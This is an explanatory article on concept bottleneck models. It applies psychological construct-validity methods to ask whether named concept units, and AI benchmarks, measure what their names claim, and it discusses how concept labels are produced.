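# Testing whether named concepts inside interpretable models measure what their names claim

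## What a concept layer is and what its names claim

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that reaches its answer in two stages. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen and named in advance, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The name and the standard form of the design come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues. In one of the paper's two examples, the network takes a knee X-ray and outputs ten numbers with labels such as "joint space narrowing medial" and "osteophytes tibia medial" (osteophytes are bone spurs). It then computes the severity of the patient's osteoarthritis from those ten numbers. Researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals around 2009, before ordinary neural networks overtook them in accuracy. The idea has since come back, and *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), by Knab, Steinmann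 and colleagues, surveyed more than a hundred papers on it, over four-fifths of which deal only with images.

Suppose a radiologist looks at a model's output for an image of a knee and sees a high number beside "bone spurs" and a grade of "severe". For that report to be true of the model, the image should at least show a bone spur. The radiologist will probably also assume that the number reflects only the spur and not, say, the patient's age as well, and that the spur is part of why the model graded the knee as severe. The label doesn't guarantee any of this, because it is only the name someone gave to a column of training data. Psychologists have the same problem with a questionnaire score called "anxiety". They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026)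 applies this term to the scores that researchers read out of neural networks.

### Two stages, two losses

The first part of a CBM, the concept encoder g, takes an input x (here the pixels of an X-ray) and outputs one value per concept. These values are the concept units. The second part, the label predictor f, takes the units and outputs the answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues made theirs from existing networks by resizing one layer to have as many neurons as there were concepts. For the knees, a standard image network feeds ten units, and a small three-layer network turns them into a grade. "Bone spurs" covers four of the ten units, one for each side of each of the two bones.

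Training such a model requires examples with both concept labels and a task label. The knee data held 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, with radiologists' readings of both the concepts and the overall grade. A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. A CBM has a concept loss, which compares each unit with its concept label, and a task loss, which compares the final answer with the task label. Only the concept loss ties the layer's ten units to their names, and without it nothing would link them to particular concepts, as in any other layer.

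The other example is bird identification, which has become a standard test for the field. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species and had online workers annotate each photograph for 312 binary concepts. Researchers call the dataset CUB. The concepts fall into 28 groups (belly colour alone has 15 options), and nearly all describe the colour, pattern or shape of a part of the bird. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the concepts, and their label predictor for birds was a single linear layer, which scores each species by a weighted sum of the concept units.

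### How far the task loss can reach

There are three usual ways of combining the two losses, and they differ in what the task loss can do to the concept units.

In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the label predictor learns separately from the true concept labels. The engineer connects the two only after training, so the task loss never influences the units and the label predictor cannot learn the encoder's quirks. However, once in use, the label predictor has to work from the encoder's imperfect predictions, which look different from the clean labels it learned from.

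Sequential training also starts with an encoder that learns from concept labels only. The engineer then freezes the encoder and trains the label predictor on its outputs. The task loss still cannot change the units, but it can train the label predictor to use any information they carry. If the encoder gave slightly higher spur scores to badly worn knees than to healthier knees with the same spurs, the label predictor could use the difference.

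Joint training adjusts both parts at once, to minimise

task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

Here the task loss does change the concept units, through the label predictor. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes a unit for departing from its label. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. At 0.01, a change that adds 1 to the summed concept loss still lowers the total loss if it takes more than 0.01 off the task loss. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no named concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model.

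Koh and colleagues describe joint training as letting the model's version of the concepts "be refined" to improve the prediction. A unit that drifts from its label because the drift helps predict the grade may become a better or worse measure of bone spurs than the label was, and the objective gives both the same score, so "refined" is a generous description. According to Knab and colleagues, none of the three training regimes has prevailed in practice.

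### What a unit can hold

Models also differ in what the encoder passes to the label predictor. With a hard unit, the encoder computes a probability and a threshold, usually 0.5, converts it to 0 or 1, so 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. A soft unit passes on the probability itself or the logit, which is the raw score before a squashing function maps it into the range from 0 to 1. Soft units are far more common. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, the sequential and joint versions used logits, while the label predictor of the independent version learned from zeros and ones.

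All of these are scalar units, a single number per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the number with a vector, to give each concept more room. For every image their network computes two vectors per concept, one to stand for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻), together with a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

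p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.

A person who inspects the model reads p. With a scalar unit, the number beside the name is the label predictor's input or a simple function of it. With a vector unit, the label predictor receives the whole vector, so "concept score" means p and "concept unit" means the vector. Because the network computes c⁺ and c⁻ from each image, the label predictor can still receive different vectors for two knees that both score 1.

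A list of concepts is rarely complete, so some models add a side channel, a route from the input to the label predictor that doesn't pass through any named concept. If a list were complete, then once you knew the value of every concept, you could learn nothing more about the answer from the image. Few people could write such a list for bird species, let alone for disease. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives an extreme case, in which a model has a linear label predictor and one extra, unnamed neuron that encodes the answer. Anyone can read the weights and see exactly how the model gets from the layer to the prediction, but the named concepts play no part in it.

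### Changing a concept by hand

In a CBM, unlike an ordinary network, a person can set a concept unit to a chosen value and let the model recompute its answer. This is called an intervention. In the knee grader, the user simply replaces the predicted value with the correct one. The bird model needs a workaround because its concept units are logits, and no logit value means exactly "true". Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training data to mark a concept as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent. They also set related concepts together, so a user who sees a red wing sets every wing-colour unit at once. With vector units, the user sets p to 1 or 0, and the mixture becomes pure c⁺ or pure c⁻.

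People intervene on concepts to correct mistakes and to see how a model's answer would change if a concept were different. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues imagine a model that has identified a medium-sized black bird with a black beak as a crow. If someone changes the size to "large" and leaves everything else alone, the answer may become "raven".

An intervention changes only the model's value for a concept, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis often enough to predict it well. Correcting the model's swelling value might then make the predicted grade more accurate, although inducing swelling in a patient's knee would not cause arthritis. The effect of an intervention also depends on the model's design. If a network predicts the concepts and the grade side by side from a shared hidden layer, editing a concept has no effect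 on the grade. If there is a side channel, the label predictor may still be using the old value through it.

### Why overseers want named concepts

A concept layer is useful to people who have to answer for a model's decisions. A radiologist who doubts a severe grade can look through the ten numbers, notice that the model has mistaken an imaging artefact for a bone spur, and correct it without retraining the model. An engineer can find out whether a wrong answer began with a misjudged concept or with a bad inference from correct ones. A concept layer could also help providers of high-risk systems comply with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (as published by the European Commission), which requires them to enable the people overseeing a system to monitor it and interpret its output correctly. The main alternative is to train an opaque network and explain it afterwards. In *Scaling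 Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that nothing in such a network's training ensures that the explanation is valid, and they have built a language model, Steerling-8B, around more than 33,000 concepts. All of these uses depend on accurate concept names. If "bone spurs" is a poor description of what the unit represents, the radiologist will correct the wrong thing and the engineer will blame the wrong part of the model.

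### Three claims in one name

Someone who reads "bone spurs: 0.9" will usually assume that the unit detects bone spurs, that it carries no other information, and that the model uses it as a radiologist would use a finding of bone spurs. Each of these assumptions can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

The most familiar claim is detection, meaning that the score should be high when there is a spur and low when there isn't, including on images from outside the training data. The usual measure is concept accuracy, the rate at which the scores match the concept labels on held-out examples. Koh and colleagues use it to estimate how well the predicted concepts match the true ones.

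A unit could pass that test perfectly and still encode other information. For example, it might give 0.90 for a spur in a fifty-year-old's knee and 0.95 for the same spur in a seventy-year-old's. Both scores correctly indicate a spur, but the second decimal place also gives the label predictor information about the patient's age. Age would be a nuisance attribute, distinct from the named concept but possibly correlated with it in the data. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) distinguish whether a unit encodes all of its concept from whether it encodes only its concept.

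They express both questions in terms of mutual information. The mutual information of A and B, written I(A;B), is how much learning one reduces your uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. If A is the toss of a fair coin, a truthful report of the result gives you one bit, which removes all your uncertainty, and the toss of a second, unrelated coin gives you zero.

Let Z be the unit's value, C the true concept and X the image. The unit encodes all of the concept when the mutual information I(Z;C) is as large as possible, which would be one bit if half of all knees had spurs. It encodes only the concept when I(Z;X|C) is zero, meaning that once you know whether the knee has a spur, the unit's value gives no further information about the image. This condition is so strict that a soft unit can break it by correctly expressing uncertainty. If the unit gives 0.6 for a spur in a blurred image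 and 0.95 for one in a sharp image, its value also carries information about the blur. Researchers call the extra information leakage when it is about the task label or another concept.

The remaining question is how the model uses the concept. Even if a unit detects spurs without error and carries no other information, the label predictor might give it a weight of zero or treat spurs as a sign of health. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition of interpretability that addresses this question. A model is interpretable to a person if, for any set of concept values, translating the model's answer into human terms gives the same result as translating the concept values into human terms and letting the person work out the answer.

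They add that correct answers don't establish what a model's units mean. In one of their examples, a model judges whether a digit is even. Its unit named "one" responds to zeros and its unit named "zero" responds to ones, but the answer is still correct because the rest of the model accounts for the swap.

"Always" is also impossible to check for a model with many concepts. A radiologist might get through the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no concepts, but the 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³. Researchers instead measure what Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls intervenability. They set more and more of the concepts to their true values and see whether the model's answers move towards the ones an expert would give. This test covers only the combinations of concepts that appear in the test data.

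## What psychologists require before a score may carry a name

Some test scores need no interpretation. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks may care only whether the score predicts good work, and can check by comparing it with later performance. A score called "anxiety" is harder to check because there is no true measurement of anxiety to compare it with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) addresses such cases. In it, Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that their test scores are assumed to reflect. They held that testers must investigate construct validity whenever no available standard fully defines the quality in question.

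### A name as a set of predictions

In their made-up example, scores on a test called X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after being told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation is 0 when two measurements have no linear relation and 1 when they rise in exact step.) That is enough to support the claim that X predicts sweating. But if the claim is that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that ambitious students would sweat too. Further results can distinguish between anxiety and ambition. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits anxiety. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

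Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that link an attribute to other attributes and to observations. On their account, explaining what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and a test can be called a measure of anxiety if its scores behave as those laws predict. Users of the test therefore have to agree on the laws. Suppose Ann counts only open assault as aggressiveness, while Ben includes suppressed hostility. A study that convinces Ben that a test measures aggressiveness should convince Ann that it doesn't. Two radiologists who disagree about whether a faint ridge of bone counts as a spur would have the same problem judging a model's bone-spur unit.

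They also refused to assume that the measure a test is checked against is better than the test. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that checks whether patients count the dots in a drawing may be just as good a sign of rigidity. Sometimes the test turns out to be the better measure. People first judged temperature by touch, and the thermometer agreed with touch only roughly. But different observers got the same reading from it, and the melting point of a given material hardly varied, so people came to trust it over touch. When Koh and colleagues describe joint training as refining a concept, they are in effect hoping that the trained unit will measure the concept better than its labels do. The unit's disagreement with its labels can't show whether it does, so they would need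 outside evidence like the melting points.

Some of this evidence yields rough numerical limits. Suppose creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The two tests then share 16% of their variance (0.40 squared), so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. The same calculation would apply to a bone-spur unit whose scores correlated at 0.40 with the X-ray machine's exposure setting, provided that spurs were unrelated to exposure.

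### When two scores agree too well

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a smaller requirement than a full network of laws, one that a researcher could meet before publishing a new test. They asked for convergent evidence, which is agreement between independent measures of the same attribute, and discriminant evidence, which shows that the score doesn't simply follow some other attribute. They wrote that "one cannot define without implying distinctions," and those distinctions also need to be checked.

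Psychology's classic failure is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Campbell and Fiske compared three of its parts with three parts of a test of general mental alertness. The social parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with the mental alertness parts at 0.29 to 0.48. These correlations gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

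Scores can also agree because researchers collected them in the same way. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, since people respond to a test's form as well as its content. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he thought far too high to reflect the teachers themselves. The raters' general impression of each teacher had influenced both ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and set out all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

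Here is such a matrix for two concept units in a bird model, with invented numbers. The units score "black wings" and "black tail". Raters who did not help label the training data judge the same two features in the same new photographs.

| | Unit: wings | Unit: tail | Raters: wings | Raters: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit: wings | – | | | |
| Unit: tail | 0.85 | – | | |
| Raters: wings | 0.70 | 0.55 | – | |
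| Raters: tail | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 | – |

Unit and raters should agree on the same concept well above chance, and at 0.70 they do. That agreement should also be higher than the agreement between a unit's score for one concept and the raters' judgement of the other, and 0.70 is higher than 0.55. But Campbell and Fiske also want a score to agree more with an independent measure of the same trait than with a different trait measured by the same method, and here both units fail. The wing unit correlates at 0.70 with the raters' view of the wings and at 0.85 with the tail unit. The raters pass, since 0.70 is above 0.40. (Campbell and Fiske compare the pattern of correlations among traits across methods as well, but that takes at least three concepts.)

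Black wings and black tails often occur together in birds, so the two units should correlate somewhat, and the raters' 0.40 is the best available estimate of how much. The excess above 0.40 suggests that the units share something besides the concepts, perhaps a response to how dark the whole bird is.

If all four scores are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a bird's wing score and its tail score has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.40), about 1.10, for the raters and √(2 − 2 × 0.85), about 0.55, for the units. The units therefore separate wings from tails half as sharply as the raters do. The raters' and units' differences correlate at only (0.70 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55) / (1.10 × 0.55), or 0.50. For a bird with black wings and a white tail, the tail score will tend to be too high or the wing score too low. Checking only whether each unit agrees with the raters would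 give a correlation of 0.70 for both, which might seem satisfactory.

Given the other numbers, the chosen value of 0.55 could have been anywhere from 0.40 to about 0.90. Below 0.40, the gaps would have to correlate at more than 1, which is impossible. Above 0.70, each unit would agree better with the raters about the wrong part of the bird than about the right one.

Random errors by careless raters can't alone explain the result, though the margin is small. Such errors do pull correlations towards zero, but to bring a true correlation of 0.85 down to 0.40, they would have to be so large that only 47% of the variance in the raters' judgements reflected the bird. No unit could then correlate with those judgements above √0.47, or about 0.69, and these units reach 0.70.

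Campbell and Fiske thought failures like this were typical of research on differences between people. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to use the matrix to decide whether to improve the method or define the concept more sharply.

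### Why the training labels can't be the second method

The dataset already has concept labels for every photograph, and using them would cost less than hiring fresh raters. But training pushed the unit to reproduce those labels, including their mistakes. Suppose the annotators glanced at each dark bird and ticked "black" for every part. The labels for wings and tails might then correlate at 0.85, and so might the units trained on them. On new photographs labeled by the same annotators, each unit might correlate with its label at 0.95. The matrix would pass because 0.95 is above 0.85, even though neither the units nor the labels properly distinguished wings from tails.

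Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Most comparisons fall somewhere between. Comparing a unit with its own labels is close to the reliability end. Comparing it with the judgments of fresh raters is closer to validity, but the raters still look at the same photograph, so a shadow across the bird could darken the wing and tail for both the raters and the units. Campbell and Fiske recommend varying the source of the data, the role of the observers and the scoring procedure. One group of raters could see only the wing and another only the tail, or the raters could use a second photograph of the same bird in different light.

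### From the score to its use

Textbooks had long divided validity into separate types, and testers could offer one type in place of another. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), replaced the types with a single judgement of whether evidence and theory justify a particular interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. In his view, validity belongs to the interpretation rather than the test itself, and it is a matter of degree that can vary with the people tested and the setting.

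Messick named two general ways in which that reading can go wrong. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the attribute, as a bone-spur unit would if it responded only to large spurs. He called this construct underrepresentation. A test can also be too broad and pick up other things, as the unit would if its score also rose with the patient's age. He called this construct-irrelevant variance. A single unit can easily have both problems, and Messick thought every assessment had both to some extent.

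Irrelevant influences can raise or lower scores. Difficult wording in a science test lowers the marks of pupils who know the science but read poorly, and a reading passage that some pupils already know raises theirs. A blurred X-ray could lower a spur score, and a marker that one hospital places mainly on X-rays of bad knees could raise it. What counts as irrelevant depends on how people define the attribute. Skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", which American mathematics teachers defined to include it.

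Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as part of validity, which remains controversial. But he held that one group's lower scores count against a test's validity only when they come from something the test misses or something irrelevant that it picks up. He laid out his view in a table with columns for interpreting and using a score, and rows for evidence and consequences. Shepard (2016) called the table a mistake because it led people to separate aspects of validity that belong together. She wants researchers to organise validation around particular uses from the start.

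In Michael Kane's approach, as Messick describes it, the researcher writes out the argument that leads from a score to a decision and looks for evidence where the argument most needs it. For example, Kane identified seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noticed that the list did not cover the way the test adds up its marks, which lets a student who is strong in some skills make up for weakness in others. Writing out the argument allows other people to find steps it leaves out.

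A bone-spur unit would need more than one such argument. If a radiologist reads the score as a finding, the argument has to connect the score to what the image shows. If the radiologist corrects the score by hand and trusts the resulting grade, the argument also has to cover how the label predictor uses the corrected value, which evidence for the first use doesn't show.

### Five kinds of evidence, as questions about a unit

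The common rulebook for American testing is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three associations. The current edition dates from 2014, and one of the three, the American Educational Research Association, announced a committee to revise it in June 2024. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists the five sources of evidence in the *Standards*. These sources apply to a concept unit with little adjustment.

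| Source of evidence | Question about a test | Question about a concept unit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the attribute? | Do the labelled examples cover everything the name covers, such as small spurs as well as large ones? |
| Response processes | Do people reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes? | Does the score depend on the part of the image that shows the concept? |
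| Internal structure | Do the items relate to one another as theory predicts? | Do the units relate to one another as the concepts do in the world? |
| Relations to other variables | Does the score follow what it should, and not what it shouldn't? | Does the score agree with independent measurements, and ignore other attributes when the concept stays the same? |
| Consequences | What happens when people use the score? | Do people who read or correct the score make better decisions? |

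Response processes get the least attention in psychology, but *Validity in Psychological Tests*, a textbook chapter, describes a case that shows why they matter. Researchers interviewed fifth-graders who were still learning English about their answers to a science test. Some had misread the questions and answered wrongly even though they knew the science. Item scores alone would hardly have revealed this. A concept unit can have the opposite problem, where its score is correct but comes from the wrong part of the image, and measuring its accuracy won't reveal that either.

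The correlation between the wing and tail units is partly evidence about internal structure. If the concepts correlate at 0.40 in the world, units that correlate at 0.85 don't have the structure of the concepts, and neither do units that correlate at zero.

### A simpler definition

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This is much simpler than the accounts above, which treat validity as a judgement about evidence. In their view, psychologists had concentrated on meaning and correlation when they should have asked what exists and what causes what.

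The causal definition is useful here because it excludes a unit that responds only to tails. Such a unit would still correlate with the raters' judgements of wings, because wings and tails tend to match, but darkening the wings would not change its score. The definition is also easy to apply to concrete concepts. A bird either has black wings or doesn't, and an experimenter can recolour the wings in a photograph and see whether the score changes. With a more abstract concept, such as sarcasm in a piece of text, it's less clear that the name refers to a single attribute.

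But the two conditions are too lenient for an overseer. If a wing unit's score rises when the wings darken and also when the tail darkens, variations in the wings do cause variations in the score, so the unit counts as valid. Yet a person who reads "black wings" takes the score to be about wings only. To test that reading, the experimenter has to recolour the tail, leave the wings alone, and check that the score does not change. Borsboom and colleagues are right that "measures" ought to mean a causal link, but an overseer also needs Campbell and Fiske's demand for discrimination, preferably tested by experiment and not just by correlation.

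### How far the comparison with psychology holds

There is some case for skipping this validation when testing only whether a unit detects its concept. Psychologists infer anxiety from behaviour because they can't observe it, while an engineer trains a unit on labels that record whether the concept is present. Cronbach and Meehl reserve construct validation for cases where no criterion is good enough, and for black wings a careful look at the bird is nearly good enough. The case is weaker for the knee model, where the label for joint space narrowing is a radiologist's reading, which is more like the psychiatrist's rating of rigidity. Even with a perfect criterion for the wings, we still wouldn't know whether the score also carries information about the tail.

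Concept models allow more precise experiments than people do. Psychologists can coach people before a retest, or instruct one group to tell the truth and another to make a good impression on an employer. Messick thought the results of such experiments were probably more illuminating than patterns of correlation. But psychologists cannot set a person's anxiety to a chosen value and leave everything else alone. In a concept model, an engineer can edit the wings in an image to test what changes the wing unit's value, or set that value directly to test what it affects. Setting the value directly provides no evidence that the unit measures wings.

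*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that models of differences between people don't support causal conclusions about any one person unless the researcher also models what goes on within that person. An engineer can avoid this difficulty with a network by giving it the same photograph with and without black wings, which tests the causal claim for that photograph directly.

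Here the unit is the test, and images take the place of people. This removes some familiar sources of error, such as people misreading questions or trying to look good. But every correlation in the matrix now depends on the choice of images. If the photographs included hardly any birds with black wings and pale tails, the raters' two judgements would correlate almost as strongly as the units do, hiding the failure. So the evaluator should look for such mismatched birds. A single encoder produces all the units, which is a built-in source of halo effects. Each training run also produces a new test, whose scores may not mean the same thing as the last one's. Psychologists study this question as measurement invariance.

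Concept units are in one respect easier to check than language models' scores on personality tests. A unit named "black wings" in a bird classifier describes the bird in the photograph, so people can check the photograph. A personality score is meant to describe the model itself. Lin points out that a model can agree with "I worry about the future" although nobody has established that it has a persistent self or anything at stake, which human anxiety presupposes. What a score can mean therefore depends on whether a person or a model took the test.

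Psychologists often fall short of these standards. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* (2021), complains that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. It is still reasonable to hold concept models to the standards, because the decisive experiments are much easier to run on a network than on people.

### The same standards in AI evaluation

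Researchers who evaluate AI have begun to borrow these ideas, mostly for benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that many harms from computer systems come from a mismatch between an attribute, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and the way a system measures it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

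The largest application of Campbell and Fiske's approach so far is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), by Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis, treating the models as test takers. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different things should agree less.

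Benchmarks for refusal of harmful requests, for bias and for detecting unsafe content often disagreed with others of the same name. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. In a regression that predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed, a shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the researchers grouped scoring formats only by whether a language model was the judge, a shared concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

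The bias benchmarks have almost exactly the same problem as the wing and tail units. A benchmark's ranking for gender bias was more similar to its own ranking for racial bias than to another benchmark's ranking for gender bias.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement doesn't prove the safety benchmarks are bad, because "bias" may cover several things that need not go together. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could explain their finding about reasoning and knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the "abilities" psychology's standard statistical models extract from benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size. Size could make any two benchmarks agree, much as a bird's overall darkness could make any two colour units agree.

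The evidence supported some of the names. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, ranked models much more like other over-refusal benchmarks than like any of the ability benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared it with. The evidence did not support the name of BBQ, a well-known test of social bias. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

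## Where concept labels come from and whether they define the concept

A unit named "bone spur" can match its labels on every X-ray and still have the wrong name, for instance if the labellers recorded only large spurs. So before anyone compares a unit with the labels, they need evidence that the labels cover what "bone spur" means.

Building a concept model requires a list of names and a decision about which ones apply to each training image. Knab and colleagues call choosing the names "concept semantics" and connecting them to images "concept grounding". People supplied both for early models. Many recent models take the names from a language model and the decisions from a vision-language model, a network that can compare images with text.

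### Labels from experts

Radiologists' readings, like those in the knee data, come closest to what another radiologist will understand by "bone spurs". But they are expensive, and for most tasks nobody has collected them.

Even careful annotators disagree, and more about some concepts than others. Agreement is usually measured by precision, the share of "present" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the annotator found. F1 is an average of the two that is low if either is low. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) reports F1 for people labelling the moral concerns expressed in online comments. The best annotator agreed with the others at an F1 of 0.87 on "care" but only 0.67 on "authority". A unit that learns from the "authority" labels therefore has a vaguer target than one that learns from the "care" labels, even if it matches its labels closely.

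A label can also change meaning between annotation and training. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, each of 14 observations is labeled positive, negative or uncertain. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) recoded every "uncertain" label as absent for its experiments. A zero for a finding then means "absent or uncertain", and a doctor who reads it as "absent" may rule out something that the original label left open. Knab and colleagues point out that a low concept value in most CBMs could mean weak evidence, evidence against the concept or no information.

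### A vote among photographs

To label the birds in CUB, Wah and colleagues took the 312 attributes from an online bird identification tool and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Five workers marked the position of each body part in each photograph, but only one worker, who was not a bird expert, judged any given colour or shape. Nobody can therefore calculate how often two workers would have agreed about the same attribute in the same photograph. Wah and colleagues warned that the attribute labels were more prone to error and more subjective than the species labels. For instance, Koh and colleagues noticed that some workers might call a species' belly red while others called it rufous, a reddish brown.

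Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it. They then dropped any concept that passed the vote in fewer than ten species, which left 112 of the 312. Later researchers mostly kept this version. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that they did so because the original labels are too noisy and voting improves performance, but adds that voting can make a model less fair.

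Voting would be a good remedy if all birds of a species looked alike and the workers' errors were random. Suppose 60 of 100 photographs show black males and 40 show brown females. The vote labels all 100 "black", which is false for every female. Votes can also split, so that if 45 workers call a belly brown and 40 call it buff, neither colour has a majority and the species gets no belly colour.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the labels before and after the vote and found that they matched on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Even unrelated labels would match often, because most concepts are absent from most birds. If each set marked a fifth of the pairs as present, they would match on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Keeping only the labels that workers felt sure about, roughly 55% of them, raised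 the agreement to just 84%, so the workers' doubts explain little of the mismatch.

In 64 to 65% of the mismatches, or nearly 12 of every 100 pairs, the worker had marked the concept as present and the vote removed it. In about 6 of every 100 pairs, the vote added a concept that the worker had not marked. Saralajew and colleagues stress that many parts are out of sight in a given photograph, but hidden parts can explain only the added concepts. The removals must come from variation within a species, split votes and workers' mistakes.

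The vote also changed the meaning of a label like "black legs" from a worker having marked black legs in this photograph to workers having marked them in most photographs of the species. The new label can be true of a bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch, and a birdwatcher might prefer the label defined this way. But the unit's score for that photograph cannot come from the legs, and a person cannot check the score by looking at them.

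If the workers' labels are correct, a unit that reported only what each photograph shows would match the voted labels about 82% of the time. The standard models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the voted labels reached about 95%, which requires picking up cues to the species and outputting the concepts typical of it. No two species have the same combination of voted labels, so a model that recognised every species could get every voted label right by looking up the species in a table.

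They also trained a network that computes each concept score from one small patch of the photograph, so that they could see where the score came from. When the network learned from the workers' original labels, the scores for body concepts came from near the right part of the bird 46% of the time. With the voted labels, this fell to 18%, and the scores came mostly from the head, which is a good guide to the species. The names, photographs and network were the same in both cases, so the change in labels alone made the scores come less often from the parts named in the concepts.

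### Labels from other models

Labeling training data by hand is impractical for a vocabulary as large as Steerling-8B's 33,000 concepts. Even for a few hundred concepts, having one model label the data for another is much cheaper.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested what this does to the labels. They used three datasets that already had reference labels. Shapes3D contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with 42 concepts for properties such as colour and shape, and the task is to say whether a red pill is present. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses", and the task is to predict gender. The third dataset was CUB, with its 112 concepts. All the models used the same list of concept names, so they differed only in where their labels came from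 and how they learned from them.

Three systems produced labels. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and the researchers trained a small classifier for each concept to turn CLIP's output into a yes-or-no label. Grounding DINO takes a phrase and draws boxes around the parts of a picture that match it. LLaVA answers questions about pictures. The table gives precision and then recall against the reference labels.

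| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

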